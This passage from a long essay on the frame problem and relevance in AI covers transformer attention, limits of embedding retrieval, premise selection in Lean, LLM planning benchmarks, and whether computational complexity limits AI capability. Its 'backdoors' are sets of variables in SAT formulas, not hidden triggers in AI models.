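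This reading fits van Rooij's own advice to analyse a narrower task when the hard inputs never occur. A learning problem that includes every source a program can sample is too broad if we want to know about human data. The qualification appears in a summary of her talk in Neerlandistiek (2024), an online magazine for Dutch studies, which describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

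Nobody has proved that human-like cognition is easy to learn, either, and Guerzhoy says his argument doesn't show this. Whether a search for a good shortcut succeeds depends on features of the environment that the theorems don't specify, such as whether partial success brings any reward.

Suppose an animal needs 40 yes-or-no traits to be set correctly. If only the complete set brings a benefit, a search has to try about 550 billion combinations on average. If each correct trait helps by itself, the search can change one trait at a time, keep the changes that help, and finish within 41 tries. A method that must work in every environment has to handle the first case, but evolution could produce capable animals if their environments were more like the second.

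Training also works better when the learning system suits the data. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect edges everywhere. The network then has much less to learn, because photographs contain similar edges all over. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same random way would preserve the information in the images but remove most of this advantage.

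A shortcut that evolution or training found in one environment can therefore fail in another. An order of cues that works for German cities may do badly in a country whose capital is a small town. Finding a new order may be easy in a given case, but the theorem about cues rules out a fast method that always finds the best one.

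## How well do trained AI systems pick out what matters?

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and no programmer tells them which facts bear on which questions. If the traveller outside King's Cross pastes a guidebook into a chatbot and asks how to get to Trafalgar Square, the model has to pick out the few useful sentences using whatever method it learned in training. If the material is too long to paste, a separate program can fetch passages from stored text, or the model can run its own searches and read the results. All of these methods are fast compared with an exact test of relevance, so the main concern is how much they miss.

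### Attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of a transformer contains several "attention heads", which control how much information each token takes from itself and the tokens before it. A head turns the current token into a list of numbers called a query, and turns every token it can look at into another list called a key. The better a key matches the query, the higher that token's score. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, its weight is

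$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a mixture of information from all the tokens in these proportions. Training adjusts how the model computes queries and keys, so the model learns which tokens to draw on.

No weight is ever exactly zero, so irrelevant tokens can crowd out a relevant one. Suppose the relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. With 100 other tokens, it gets 60 per cent of the weight. With 10,000, it gets 1.5 per cent. To get half the weight again, it would need a score of about 9.2, and among a million other tokens it would need 13.8. The necessary lead therefore grows slowly, but the model has to have learned to produce it. (A real model has many heads and layers, so one head's failure need not spoil the answer.)

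A large weight doesn't prove that a token is relevant either. If later layers don't use what the head passed on, changing the token won't change the answer.

Like Dennett's robot R2D1, a transformer examines every item, including the irrelevant ones, but each check is a short calculation and the hardware performs enormous numbers of them in parallel. Long texts still require a lot of computation, because each head compares every token with all the earlier ones. Reading $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons per head, which is 500 billion for a million tokens, and a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

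### Retrieval and repeated searches

Vector retrieval does most of its computation before the question arrives. A trained network called an embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is called the dimension. When a question comes in, the model turns it into a vector too, and a program returns the documents whose vectors point in directions most similar to that of the question's vector.

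Comparing the question with all 265,348 documents, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, takes about 204 million multiplications, or a fifth of a second at a billion multiplications per second. At that speed, a trillion documents would take nearly nine days. Index programs avoid most of the comparisons by grouping similar vectors in advance, but they sometimes miss the best match.

This method's weakness is that the embedding model has to summarise each document before anyone asks the question. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a document together and scores how well they match. Reranking the whole store would take too long, so these systems usually rerank only the top few dozen results from the vector search. The reranker can't recover a document that the search missed.

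A language model can also work as an agent, which means that it uses tools over many steps. It writes a query, reads the results, and decides what to search for next. This can uncover a document whose relevance only becomes clear after reading another one. The costs of the three methods grow differently:

| Method | Work before the question | Work for each question, with $n$ items |
|---|---|---|
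| Attention over everything | none | about $n^2/2$ comparisons per head to read the items, then about $n$ for each token of the answer |
| Vector retrieval | turn $n$ items into vectors, once | $n$ short comparisons, or far fewer with an index |
| An agent's searches | the same as for its search tool | one retrieval per search, plus reading the results |

The amount of computation an agent needs depends more on how many searches it makes than on the size of the document store. But the agent has to decide when to stop searching, which is Fodor's "Hamlet's problem". It also never sees documents that its queries don't bring up.

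### What vectors of fixed length cannot represent

Vector retrieval has a limit unrelated to running time. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked what it would take to retrieve any set of $k$ documents from a store of $n$. For each set, some query must give every document in the set a higher score than every document outside it. They also required a clear gap between the two groups' scores, because small errors could otherwise change the order.

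Suppose all vectors have length 1, so that scores run from −1 to 1, and call the required gap $2\gamma$. The proof packs balls into a larger ball:

1. Take two different sets of $k$ documents, and the query that retrieves each. The first set contains some document A that the second lacks, and the second contains some document B that the first lacks.
2. The first query must score A at least $2\gamma$ above B, and the second must score B at least $2\gamma$ above A. This is possible only if the two queries are at least $2\gamma$ apart.
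3. Draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every query. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$.
4. In $d$ dimensions, the large ball has $(1 + 1/\gamma)^d$ times the volume of a small one, so there can't be more queries than that.

Each set needs its own query, and therefore

$$\binom{n}{k} \leq \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

where the left-hand side is the number of sets of $k$ documents. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues regard as roughly standard, the dimension must be at least:

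| Documents | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100,000,000 | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000. The limit is therefore serious if a search must be able to return every possible set of 1,000 documents from a million, but mild if the sets contain only ten.

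One could object that the theorem's standard is too strict, because few people will ever want most of these sets. Weller and colleagues reply that users can create unusual combinations with a single "or", as in a request for novels from 1849 or by George Sand. That example comes from QUEST, a test collection with 325,000 documents and 20 right answers per query. About $7 \times 10^{91}$ sets of answers are possible, and QUEST's 3,357 queries cover almost none of them, so good test scores are weak evidence of how a model handles unusual requests. But the theorem doesn't identify which sets a given model will fail to retrieve, and it doesn't apply when users can accept a few wrong documents.

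Weller and colleagues tested how many documents vectors can handle at best by adjusting the vectors directly, without a language model, until every pair of documents could be retrieved. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the adjustment failed. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated a maximum of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

The paper treats these figures as a ceiling for any embedding model, but the experiment shows only what its method of adjusting vectors could find. Four dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair from a store of any size, provided that each pair only has to outscore the other items by some margin, however tiny. This works because, for any two points on a known curve in four-dimensional space, some direction favours those two over all the others. The margins shrink as more points are added, so the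 arrangement is useless in practice, but it means that a failed search for vectors doesn't prove that none exist.

### More documents and different words

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two right answers. The answers all come from a group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

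In a test with 50,000 documents, the best embedding models of 2025 struggled to get 20 per cent of the right answers into their first 100 results. When all but 46 of the documents were removed, the best model still found fewer than 60 per cent of the right answers in its first two results. The removed documents therefore explain only part of the failure.

The theorem doesn't explain the rest, because vectors that Weller and colleagues adjusted directly could represent all the pairs among 46 documents in 12 dimensions, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. A lack of training on similar questions doesn't seem to be the reason either. Training a model on such questions raised the share of right answers in its first ten results from almost nothing to 2.8 per cent at most. Only training on the test questions solved the problem. Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in how the models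 are built.

Two other methods did much better. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It came close to a perfect score. Weller and colleagues also gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly.

BM25 fails when a relevant document uses different words from the query. It is a refined version of the syntactical check from propositional logic, and like that check it goes by what a text mentions. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, while the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 39 per cent.

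Reading every document takes a lot of computation when the store is large. If each LIMIT document were 200 tokens long, the full set would come to 10 million tokens, and each attention head would have to make about 50 trillion comparisons. This is why practical systems search with vectors first and then carefully read only the results.

### Which lemmas does a proof need?

In most fields, it is hard to tell whether a system has found everything relevant, because nobody has a complete list. Formal mathematics comes closer to having one. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its main library, Mathlib, contains well over a hundred thousand definitions and theorems, and each proof in it records the earlier results it relies on, called premises or lemmas. Researchers can therefore hide a proof, ask a program which premises the proof needs, and compare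 the program's answer with the recorded premises.

A different proof may use different premises, so the list isn't the only right answer. A library lemma is also never strictly necessary, since a prover could always prove it again from scratch. Removing the lemma changes how much work the proof takes, but not whether the theorem is true or provable, so this is a more practical kind of relevance than the one the change test measures.

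Choosing premises from a large library is called premise selection. It is one part of a "hammer", a tool that fills in small steps of a proof automatically. The hammer selects some premises, translates them and the goal into the language of an external proving program, and turns any proof that comes back into one Lean can check. Proving programs slow down when they have too many premises to combine, so a hammer can't just pass them the whole library.

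MePo, an older method that Jia Meng and Lawrence Paulson published in 2009, chooses facts by a hand-written rule. It starts with the symbols in the goal and picks library facts that share them, giving more weight to rare symbols. It then adds the symbols in those facts to its list and repeats the process.

Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with their own learned selector, LeanPremise, in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*. LeanPremise turns the goal and each of 265,348 premises into vectors and returns the premises whose vectors are closest to the goal's. They trained it on 5.8 million pairs, each a stage in a proof and a premise the proof used. Training moved the vectors in each pair closer together and pushed away the vectors of premises the proof didn't use.

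They tested the selectors on theorems they had kept out of the training data. In the table, "needed premises found" means the average share of a proof's premises among the selector's first 32 choices. The last column counts a theorem if any of four versions of the hammer proved it:

| Selector | Parameters | Needed premises found | Proved by the full hammer | Proved by any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
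| None | – | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| MePo | – | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| ReProver | 218 million | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| LeanPremise, small | 23 million | 67.8% | 27.9% | 31.9% |
| LeanPremise, medium | 33 million | 68.1% | 28.5% | 30.7% |
| LeanPremise, large | 82 million | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| The premises from the human proof | – | 100% | 41.0% | 43.0% |

The large version of LeanPremise found far more of the needed premises than MePo did, but using it instead of MePo raised the share of theorems the full hammer proved by only 3.8 percentage points. A single missing premise can block a proof, so finding most of them may not help. Even with exactly the right premises, the hammer failed on more than half the theorems. Some involved features of Lean that it couldn't translate, and others required induction or arithmetic, which the proving programs couldn't handle.

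The large version of the learned selector has about three and a half times as many parameters as the small one, but the full hammer proved only 2.2 percentage points more of the theorems with it. Adding MePo, the hand-written rule, helped more. The full hammer proved 35.9 per cent of the theorems with at least one of the two selectors, so they often succeed on different theorems.

Zhu and colleagues retrained ReProver, an earlier learned selector, on the new data. It is the largest model in the table, but its developers designed it to find premises for the next step of a proof, while a hammer has to prove the whole goal. The full hammer proved fewer theorems with ReProver than with no selector, perhaps because useless premises took up the prover's time.

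LeanPremise takes about a second per query on an ordinary server and also works for premises it has never seen. On six projects outside Mathlib, the full hammer proved an average of 20.7 per cent of theorems when LeanPremise chose the premises, compared with 14.9 per cent without any premises and 26.1 per cent with the premises from the human proofs.

People still made some of the decisions about relevance in advance. Zhu and colleagues blacklisted 479 elementary logical theorems because the selector kept recommending them although they never helped the hammer. This is a small example of Fodor's complaint that programs succeed because programmers have already decided what matters. But the number of blacklisted theorems is only about 0.2 per cent of the number of premises in the library, and the other decisions about relevance came from training.

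### Planning the proof before searching

Small steps often share symbols or wording with the lemmas they need. Whole theorems may not. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSearch v2*, give the example of proving that, for a prime number $p$, the polynomial

$$\frac{x^p - 1}{x - 1}$$

doesn't factor into simpler polynomials with whole-number coefficients. A short proof uses three lemmas from distant parts of Mathlib. Two of them are about "cyclotomic polynomials", a term that doesn't appear in the problem. Someone who has never thought of that route has no reason to search for these lemmas.

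The relevant lemmas therefore depend on the plan for the proof, while a sensible plan depends on which lemmas exist. LeanSearch v2 goes back and forth between the two:

1. A language model sketches a proof in ordinary language and writes a search query for each step.
2. A vector search finds candidates for each query, and a reranker reorders the best 50.
3. A second language model discards candidates that wouldn't help. It may discard them all.
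4. A judge, which is also a language model, decides whether the library can support the sketch. If it can't, the judge explains which steps failed and the first model revises the sketch, up to three times.

The third step matters because a search program always returns something. If the filter rejects every result, the judge can infer that the library probably has nothing for that step and that a different proof might work better.

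Gao and colleagues tested the system on 69 research-level theorems. Experts sorted the premises of each proof into groups of interchangeable lemmas, with about three groups per theorem, and added alternative proofs for some theorems. These are some of the results:

| System | Groups found in the first 10 results | Theorems with a complete set in the first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LeanPremise | 4.8% | 5.8% |
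| LeanStateSearch | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| DIVER | 38.0% | 37.7% |
| LeanSearch v2 | 46.1% | 43.5% |

LeanPremise found 9.9 per cent of the needed premises here with 30 results, compared with 72.7 per cent with 32 results in its own test. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the system and the task, because selectors like LeanPremise look for facts that advance the current step. The two tests also count different premises as correct. Zhu and colleagues counted about 12 per goal, including those that Lean's automatic tools had used implicitly. A relevance filter can therefore do well on one task and very poorly on another that looks similar.

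Even LeanSearch v2 missed part of every known proof for more than half the theorems, but it still helped a prover considerably. Gao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred graduate-level algebra problems and up to eight rounds to correct its mistakes. Claude solved four without retrieval, 16 with the best rival retriever and 20 with LeanSearch v2. On 50 of the research-level theorems, the numbers were two, five and seven. The benefit of retrieval is clear, but the differences between the best retrievers are small enough to be partly chance.

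The prover in this experiment followed a simple routine, but Gao and colleagues note that more capable agents can make up for a poor retriever by rewording their queries many times or by proving the missing lemmas themselves. A poor retriever may slow such agents down more than it reduces the number of proofs they find.

### Following the links

In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) make more use of how Mathlib is organised. Lean records which results each definition and theorem relies on, so they could represent the library as a network linking each result to the ones it uses.

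LeanGraphSearch begins with an ordinary vector search and reranking. It then scores items by how often a walker would visit them if it started at one of the search results, followed the links at random, and occasionally jumped back to one of the original results. The most visited items are the ones that many of the search results rely on, directly or indirectly. The system adds these to the candidates, has the reranker score all the candidates against the original question, and combines those scores with the scores from the walk. It can therefore find a lemma that shares no vocabulary with the question, as long as similar theorems depend on it.

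Xu and colleagues tested the system on 810 queries that each describe a single library entry. The right entry was among the first 100 results for 94.7 per cent of them, compared with 82.7 per cent for LeanSearch v2. Gao and colleagues had reported 85.8 per cent for their own system on the same queries, so the gain may be closer to nine points than twelve.

The gains were smaller on the 69 research-level theorems. The share with a complete set of premises in the first 50 results rose from 41.3 to 44.2 per cent, a gain of about two theorems. The share of groups in the first ten results fell from 48.2 to 47.0 per cent. In proof tests, LeanGraphSearch improved the success rate by up to 40 per cent over the same prover without search, and by at most 10 per cent over LeanSearch v2.

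These experiments also give some idea of what newer language models contribute. Gao and colleagues had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to plan the searches. Xu and colleagues ran LeanSearch v2 again with two later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, and averaged the results:

| LeanSearch v2 on the 69 theorems | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With the two later models |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found in the first 10 results | 46.1% | 48.2% |
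| Groups found in the first 20 results | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Complete set in the first 20 results | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| Complete set in the first 50 results | 43.5% | 41.3% |

One theorem corresponds to about 1.4 points in the last two rows, so the later models brought at most a small improvement. Both experiments used much the same vector search and library, and these may limit the system.

Following links works here because things that matter together are stored together, which is also how Sperber and Wilson explained people's success. But Mathlib is unusual in having a complete record of its links, because Lean would reject a proof that relied on anything else. A company's emails or a person's memories have no such record, so a system would have to guess where the links are before following them.

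### Direct tests of the frame problem

A few researchers have tested language models on the frame problem itself. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked models to act as a city guide and gave them ten facts about the city, including children playing in a square, an apartment building that might collapse at any moment, a broken-down car, train delays and mimosa in bloom. The model had to say which facts affected a visitor's choice of route to the library and which it could ignore, and then suggest a route. The same prompt added that the path near the café had closed and that the visitor wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards.

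The second request improves the test because it changes what is relevant. Train delays don't matter to somebody walking to the library unless they will later catch a train.

Oka tried 13 models or versions of models, five times each, without giving them any examples. ChatGPT-4o then scored every answer from 0 to 10 on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. These are some of the average totals, out of 60:

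| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | undisclosed | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | undisclosed | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | undisclosed | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | undisclosed | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8 billion | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 3 billion | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1 billion | 1.8 |

The other six, all small open models, scored between 0 and 19. Of the two Llama models in the table, the smaller gave almost no usable answers, while the one three times its size gave partly adequate ones. Oka concludes that certain closed models are beginning to have a substantial ability to deal with the problem.

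The evidence is too thin for that. It comes from one scenario, and the only judge was a language model that also took part and came second. Oka hid the models' names from the judge but did not check its scores against a person's. Several small models gave the same answer all five times, so for them the five trials amount to one. The prompt contains no map, so there is no correct route to check answers against. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Nearly all the large models already scored well above the small ones on a task this easy, so the test would probably not distinguish between current models.

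In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) studied the narrow frame problem, where there are definite right answers. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024, on questions about simple planning worlds with blocks, trucks or crates. Each question describes a starting state and a series of up to 19 actions, and the model has to say what is true at the end.

When they went through the wrong answers, they found that many resembled classic difficulties in reasoning about actions:

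- Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that the action had nothing to do with, or failed to update one that it did affect. This is the frame problem.
- Sometimes a model missed an indirect effect. If somebody takes the top block off a stack and puts it on the table, the block underneath becomes clear, but the model recorded only what happened to the block that moved. Researchers call this the ramification problem.
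- Sometimes a model overlooked that an action's preconditions held, or invented extra ones and declared a possible action impossible. Wu and Liu link this to the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing everything that an action requires.

A conventional program using STRIPS never makes the first of these mistakes, because it changes only the facts listed in the action's effects. Wu and Liu tried to get the language models to work similarly with a method called ProRAC. It prompts the model separately for each action, giving it the current state and a description of the rules and asking for the complete new state. The model then answers the question from the final state.

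The method often helped a lot. In a domain called Mystery, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions about the effects of actions rose from 52 to 100 per cent, although two worked examples in the prompt had already brought it to 91 per cent. The weaker GPT-4o-mini often did no better with the method than without it.

ProRAC also failed in a domain called Visitall, where the starting state lists every connection between locations. GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the whole state fell from 80 to 53 per cent. Wu and Liu suggest that the long list made it hard for the model to extract what mattered and update it correctly. ProRAC requires the model to restate everything after each action, including what hasn't changed, so it brings back some of the work that STRIPS avoids.

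Wu and Liu describe the kinds of error but don't count them, so we can't tell how often the frame problem caused them. They also corrected the mistakes they noticed in one benchmark's answer key, but they couldn't check all of it.

### When the tester already knows what is relevant

Neither of these tests shows whether a model would think of the relevant facts unprompted, which is the hardest part of the broad frame problem. Oka chose and listed ten facts, and a program could check all 1,024 subsets of them in an instant. A real guide might also know that the library closes early on Wednesdays, but a model would have to go beyond Oka's list to raise such a point. In Wu and Liu's planning worlds, the description contains everything that could matter.

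This is hard to avoid in any test with an answer key, because whoever writes the key has to decide what is relevant. LIMIT has the same limitation, since Weller and colleagues decided who likes what. The theorem-proving tests go further, because they have hundreds of thousands of candidates that nobody picked with the question in mind. But they still use a bounded library written in one language, and the goal is exact.

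One way around the problem is to score the result instead of the selection. Lean accepts any valid proof, including one that uses lemmas no expert thought of, so the number of theorems proved doesn't depend on anyone's list of relevant premises. Outside mathematics, a tester could check whether a plan works. But if the plan fails, it may be hard to tell whether the planner overlooked something relevant or reasoned badly about what it had found. The hammer that failed on more than half its theorems despite having all the right premises shows that bad reasoning can be a common cause.

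## What does more computing power buy?

A faster machine lets a planner consider more facts, but how many more depends on how quickly the cost of its method grows. Suppose a planner can handle 50 yes-or-no facts with each of the methods below, and then moves to a machine a million times faster:

| Growth of the cost with $n$ facts | Facts it can handle on the new machine |
|---|---|
| $2^n$ | 70 |
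| $1.1^n$ | 195 |
| $n^{10}$ | 199 |
| $n^3$ | 5,000 |
| $n$ | 50,000,000 |

An exact relevance test that tries every situation belongs in the first row, so it can handle only 20 more facts, as in Nebel's example. If the number of steps grows as $n^3$, the planner can handle 100 times as many facts, because $100^3$ is a million. But exponential growth doesn't always make a method impractical. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) points out that a method taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking $n^{10000}$.

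More computing power helps more if the planner can settle for probable relevance. A program needs roughly $1/p$ random trials to detect a fact with influence $p$, so a million times more trials will reveal facts that matter a million times less often. On the ticket machine with forty questions, the program needed 760 billion trials for an even chance of detecting that the means of payment matters, which takes 13 minutes at a billion trials a second. With sixty questions, it would take 25 years at the same speed, so the time still grows exponentially with the number of questions if the planner must not miss anything.

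A better method can save more time than any likely improvement in hardware. The simple method took about 35 years to help the reasoner with a million beliefs remove every contradiction by giving up at most 40 of them. Gottlob and Szeider, in *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Artificial Intelligence, Constraint Satisfaction, and Database Problems*, report a method whose time grows as $1.273^k + nk$, where $n$ is the number of beliefs she holds and $k$ is the number she may give up. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 40 million steps, or 0.04 seconds. To finish that quickly with the simple method, she would need a machine 27 billion times faster.

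Much of the speedup comes from the plus sign, which means that a fast first stage shrinks the problem and the exponential work applies only to what is left. For example, any belief that contradicts more than 40 others must be given up, because keeping it would mean giving up all of those. Once such beliefs are gone, 40 removals can resolve at most 1,600 contradictions, so if more remain, she can't make her beliefs consistent within the limit. The exponential search therefore never has to deal with more than 1,600 contradictions, however many beliefs she started with.

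Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a theorem that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when a program can quickly shrink every instance to a core like this. They interpret a hardness result as a limit on how large an instance a finite system can comfortably solve. When relevance must be decided exactly, more computing power raises that limit by only a few facts in the worst case. How much this matters depends on how often the worst case occurs.

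### Why real instances are often easier

Programs regularly solve satisfiability problems that are far too large to solve by trying every setting of their variables. In *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, Williams, Gomes and Selman report that by 2003 solvers could handle formulas from planning and hardware checking with up to a million variables and five million clauses. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a larger case from 2012, in which the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen had translated a satellite task with 989,250 possible actions into a formula with nearly 20 million variables. His program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice.

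(Planning is PSPACE-complete, so this translation has a catch. The formula covers only plans up to a fixed number of time steps, in this case 20. For the counter with 50 bits, it would have to cover about $10^{15}$ steps.)

Williams, Gomes and Selman explain such successes by what they call backdoors. A solver contains a fast simplification procedure that either settles a formula or stops without an answer. A backdoor is a set of variables with at least one setting that lets the procedure find a solution. In a strong backdoor, every setting lets the procedure either find a solution or show that there is none with that setting. Suppose a formula has thousands of three-part clauses, and each clause contains at least one of the same ten variables. Once those ten have values, every clause is either satisfied or has at most two parts left, and formulas with two-part clauses are easy to solve.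 The ten variables are therefore a strong backdoor, and quick checks of their 1,024 possible settings are enough to settle the formula.

Williams and colleagues found backdoors of 12 to 53 variables in five practical problems. The smallest was in a logistics planning problem with 6,783 variables, and its 12 variables have only 4,096 possible settings. The largest made up only 0.6 per cent of the variables in its formula, but its 53 variables have about $9 \times 10^{15}$ possible settings, which would take more than three months to try at a billion a second.

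The solver also has to find the backdoor, which is a hard problem in general. There are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783, so solvers rely on heuristics, such as starting with the variables that simplify the formula most. Suppose a heuristic picks a backdoor variable half the time and gives it the right value half the time. A solver that stops each failed attempt early and restarts would then need about 17 million short attempts on average to get all 12 right in a row, which is feasible. Williams and colleagues prove that, with a constant success rate per variable, restarting takes polynomial time if the size of the backdoor grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of variables.

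This explanation assumes a heuristic that already tends to choose the variables that matter. Fodor wanted that ability explained, and a small backdoor doesn't explain it.

The measurements also cover only the case where a fact is relevant. All five formulas had solutions, so in Kwisthout's reduction from SAT each would correspond to a relevant fact. To show that a fact is irrelevant, a program needs a strong backdoor, and Williams and colleagues were still adapting their program to look for those.

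A backdoor's size isn't a complete measure of difficulty either. In *The Backdoor Key*, Ruan, Kautz and Horvitz (2004) found that in some structured problems, the share of the backdoor that belongs to a subset they call the key predicted difficulty well. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) shows that, under an unproved complexity assumption, some formulas have backdoors that are easy to find but whose correct values are hard to find. Random formulas with three-part clauses don't seem to have small backdoors, and in the early 2000s solvers could typically handle such formulas only up to a few hundred variables.

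Low treewidth may explain some of the easy cases. Gottlob and Szeider report a general belief that many practical problems have it. But finding a network's treewidth is NP-hard, and the algorithm that checks any fixed width in linear time has a constant factor too large for practical use.

Some problems are hard for solvers even though a person can see the answer at once. Aaronson's example is a formula stating that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Solvers of the time would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, and mathematicians have proved that large classes of algorithms can't avoid this. If a ticket machine's conditions required 1,001 passengers to have their own seats on a train with 1,000 seats, a person would see that nobody can buy a ticket, so the means of payment is irrelevant. To see this, the solver needs a way to count,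 which a faster processor doesn't provide.

### Is complexity a barrier to very capable AI?

Some writers have argued from complexity theory that AI can't become much more capable than people. They claim that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small instances. The best agent could solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, so it would gain only slightly more and have only a slightly greater effect on the world. Gwern takes this argument mainly from two blog posts by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who notes that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s but still find molecules hard to model.

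Naam also considers AI systems that design their successors. If the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could produce a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70 per cent of its own level. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. He adds that Naam's model holds computing resources fixed, while a capable AI could obtain more.

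Gwern disputes nearly every other step too. A nearly exact solution may be easy to find even when an exact one is intractable. By 2007, for instance, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Changing the task may also help. If a warehouse's owner puts lines and barcodes on the floor, a robot that sees less well than a person can follow them and ignore most of what the warehouse looks like. The owner has created the stable surroundings that make it tractable to decide what is relevant.

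Small advantages can also have large effects. Under the chess rating system, the leading program in 2016 had an expected score of 94 per cent against the best human player at his peak. If we count every game as a win or a loss, the program would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time.

Perhaps the most important reply is that the same theorems apply to people. Aaronson writes that when theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean one that seems at least as hard for people as for computers. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve NP-hard problems.

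A comparison between species supports the same conclusion. By Gwern's figures, people have 113 times as many neurons as cats. If thinking were a blind search through combinations of facts, the extra neurons would let a person consider only about seven more facts than a cat, which is too few to explain how much more capable people are.

These replies seem to defeat the argument as Naam stated it, but they don't make complexity theory useless. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, comes close to calling it useless when it denies that the theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI or people. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Complexity no bar to AI* objects that a problem's complexity is a decent guide to its difficulty. We can sort lists quickly and we struggle to simulate quantum systems, as the theory predicts. The commenter thinks the best guide is how hard it is to find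 an approximate answer in an average case.

Aaronson adds that almost all complexity theorists believe some NP problems are hard on average as well as in the worst case, an assumption modern cryptography depends on. Gwern points out that spies get round encryption by intercepting computers in the post or exploiting faulty software. This changes the problem, but it works only if there is a weakness somewhere else. Without one, even a million times more computing power may not help the spy.

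Another objection to applying the theory is that it describes how the number of steps grows with problem size, while real problems have a fixed size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about $10^{60}$ steps, which is a constant, so strictly speaking a theorem about growth doesn't apply to it. Aaronson accepts this but replies that constant factors are rarely extreme enough to make the theory misleading. Chess lends support to both sides, since no computer can play it perfectly but computers easily beat the best human players.

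The argument from small advantages is most convincing for contests like this one, where a program only has to find better moves than its opponent. A planner that is slightly better than any human chemist may still miss the one interaction that makes a new drug dangerous.

Gwern thinks that complexity classes offer little guidance about what an agent can do, and that setting a limit requires much more detailed analysis of particular algorithms, data and tasks. His essay removes one reason to expect AI planners to be weak, but we need measurements to show how capable they will be.

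### How well do language models plan?

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared language models with conventional planners on 360 new tasks, 45 from each of eight domains. The block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, or 228,006 facts by Bylander's count. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

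The researchers also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but a language model can no longer use the meaning of words such as "drive" to judge what matters. These are the numbers of tasks solved in the paper's revised version of 2026:

| System | Standard tasks | Renamed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
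| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (conventional) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks overall than the best conventional planner, but the results differed widely between domains. The model solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But it solved only 16 of the tasks about planetary rovers, where the conventional planners solved between 28 and 34. The language models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

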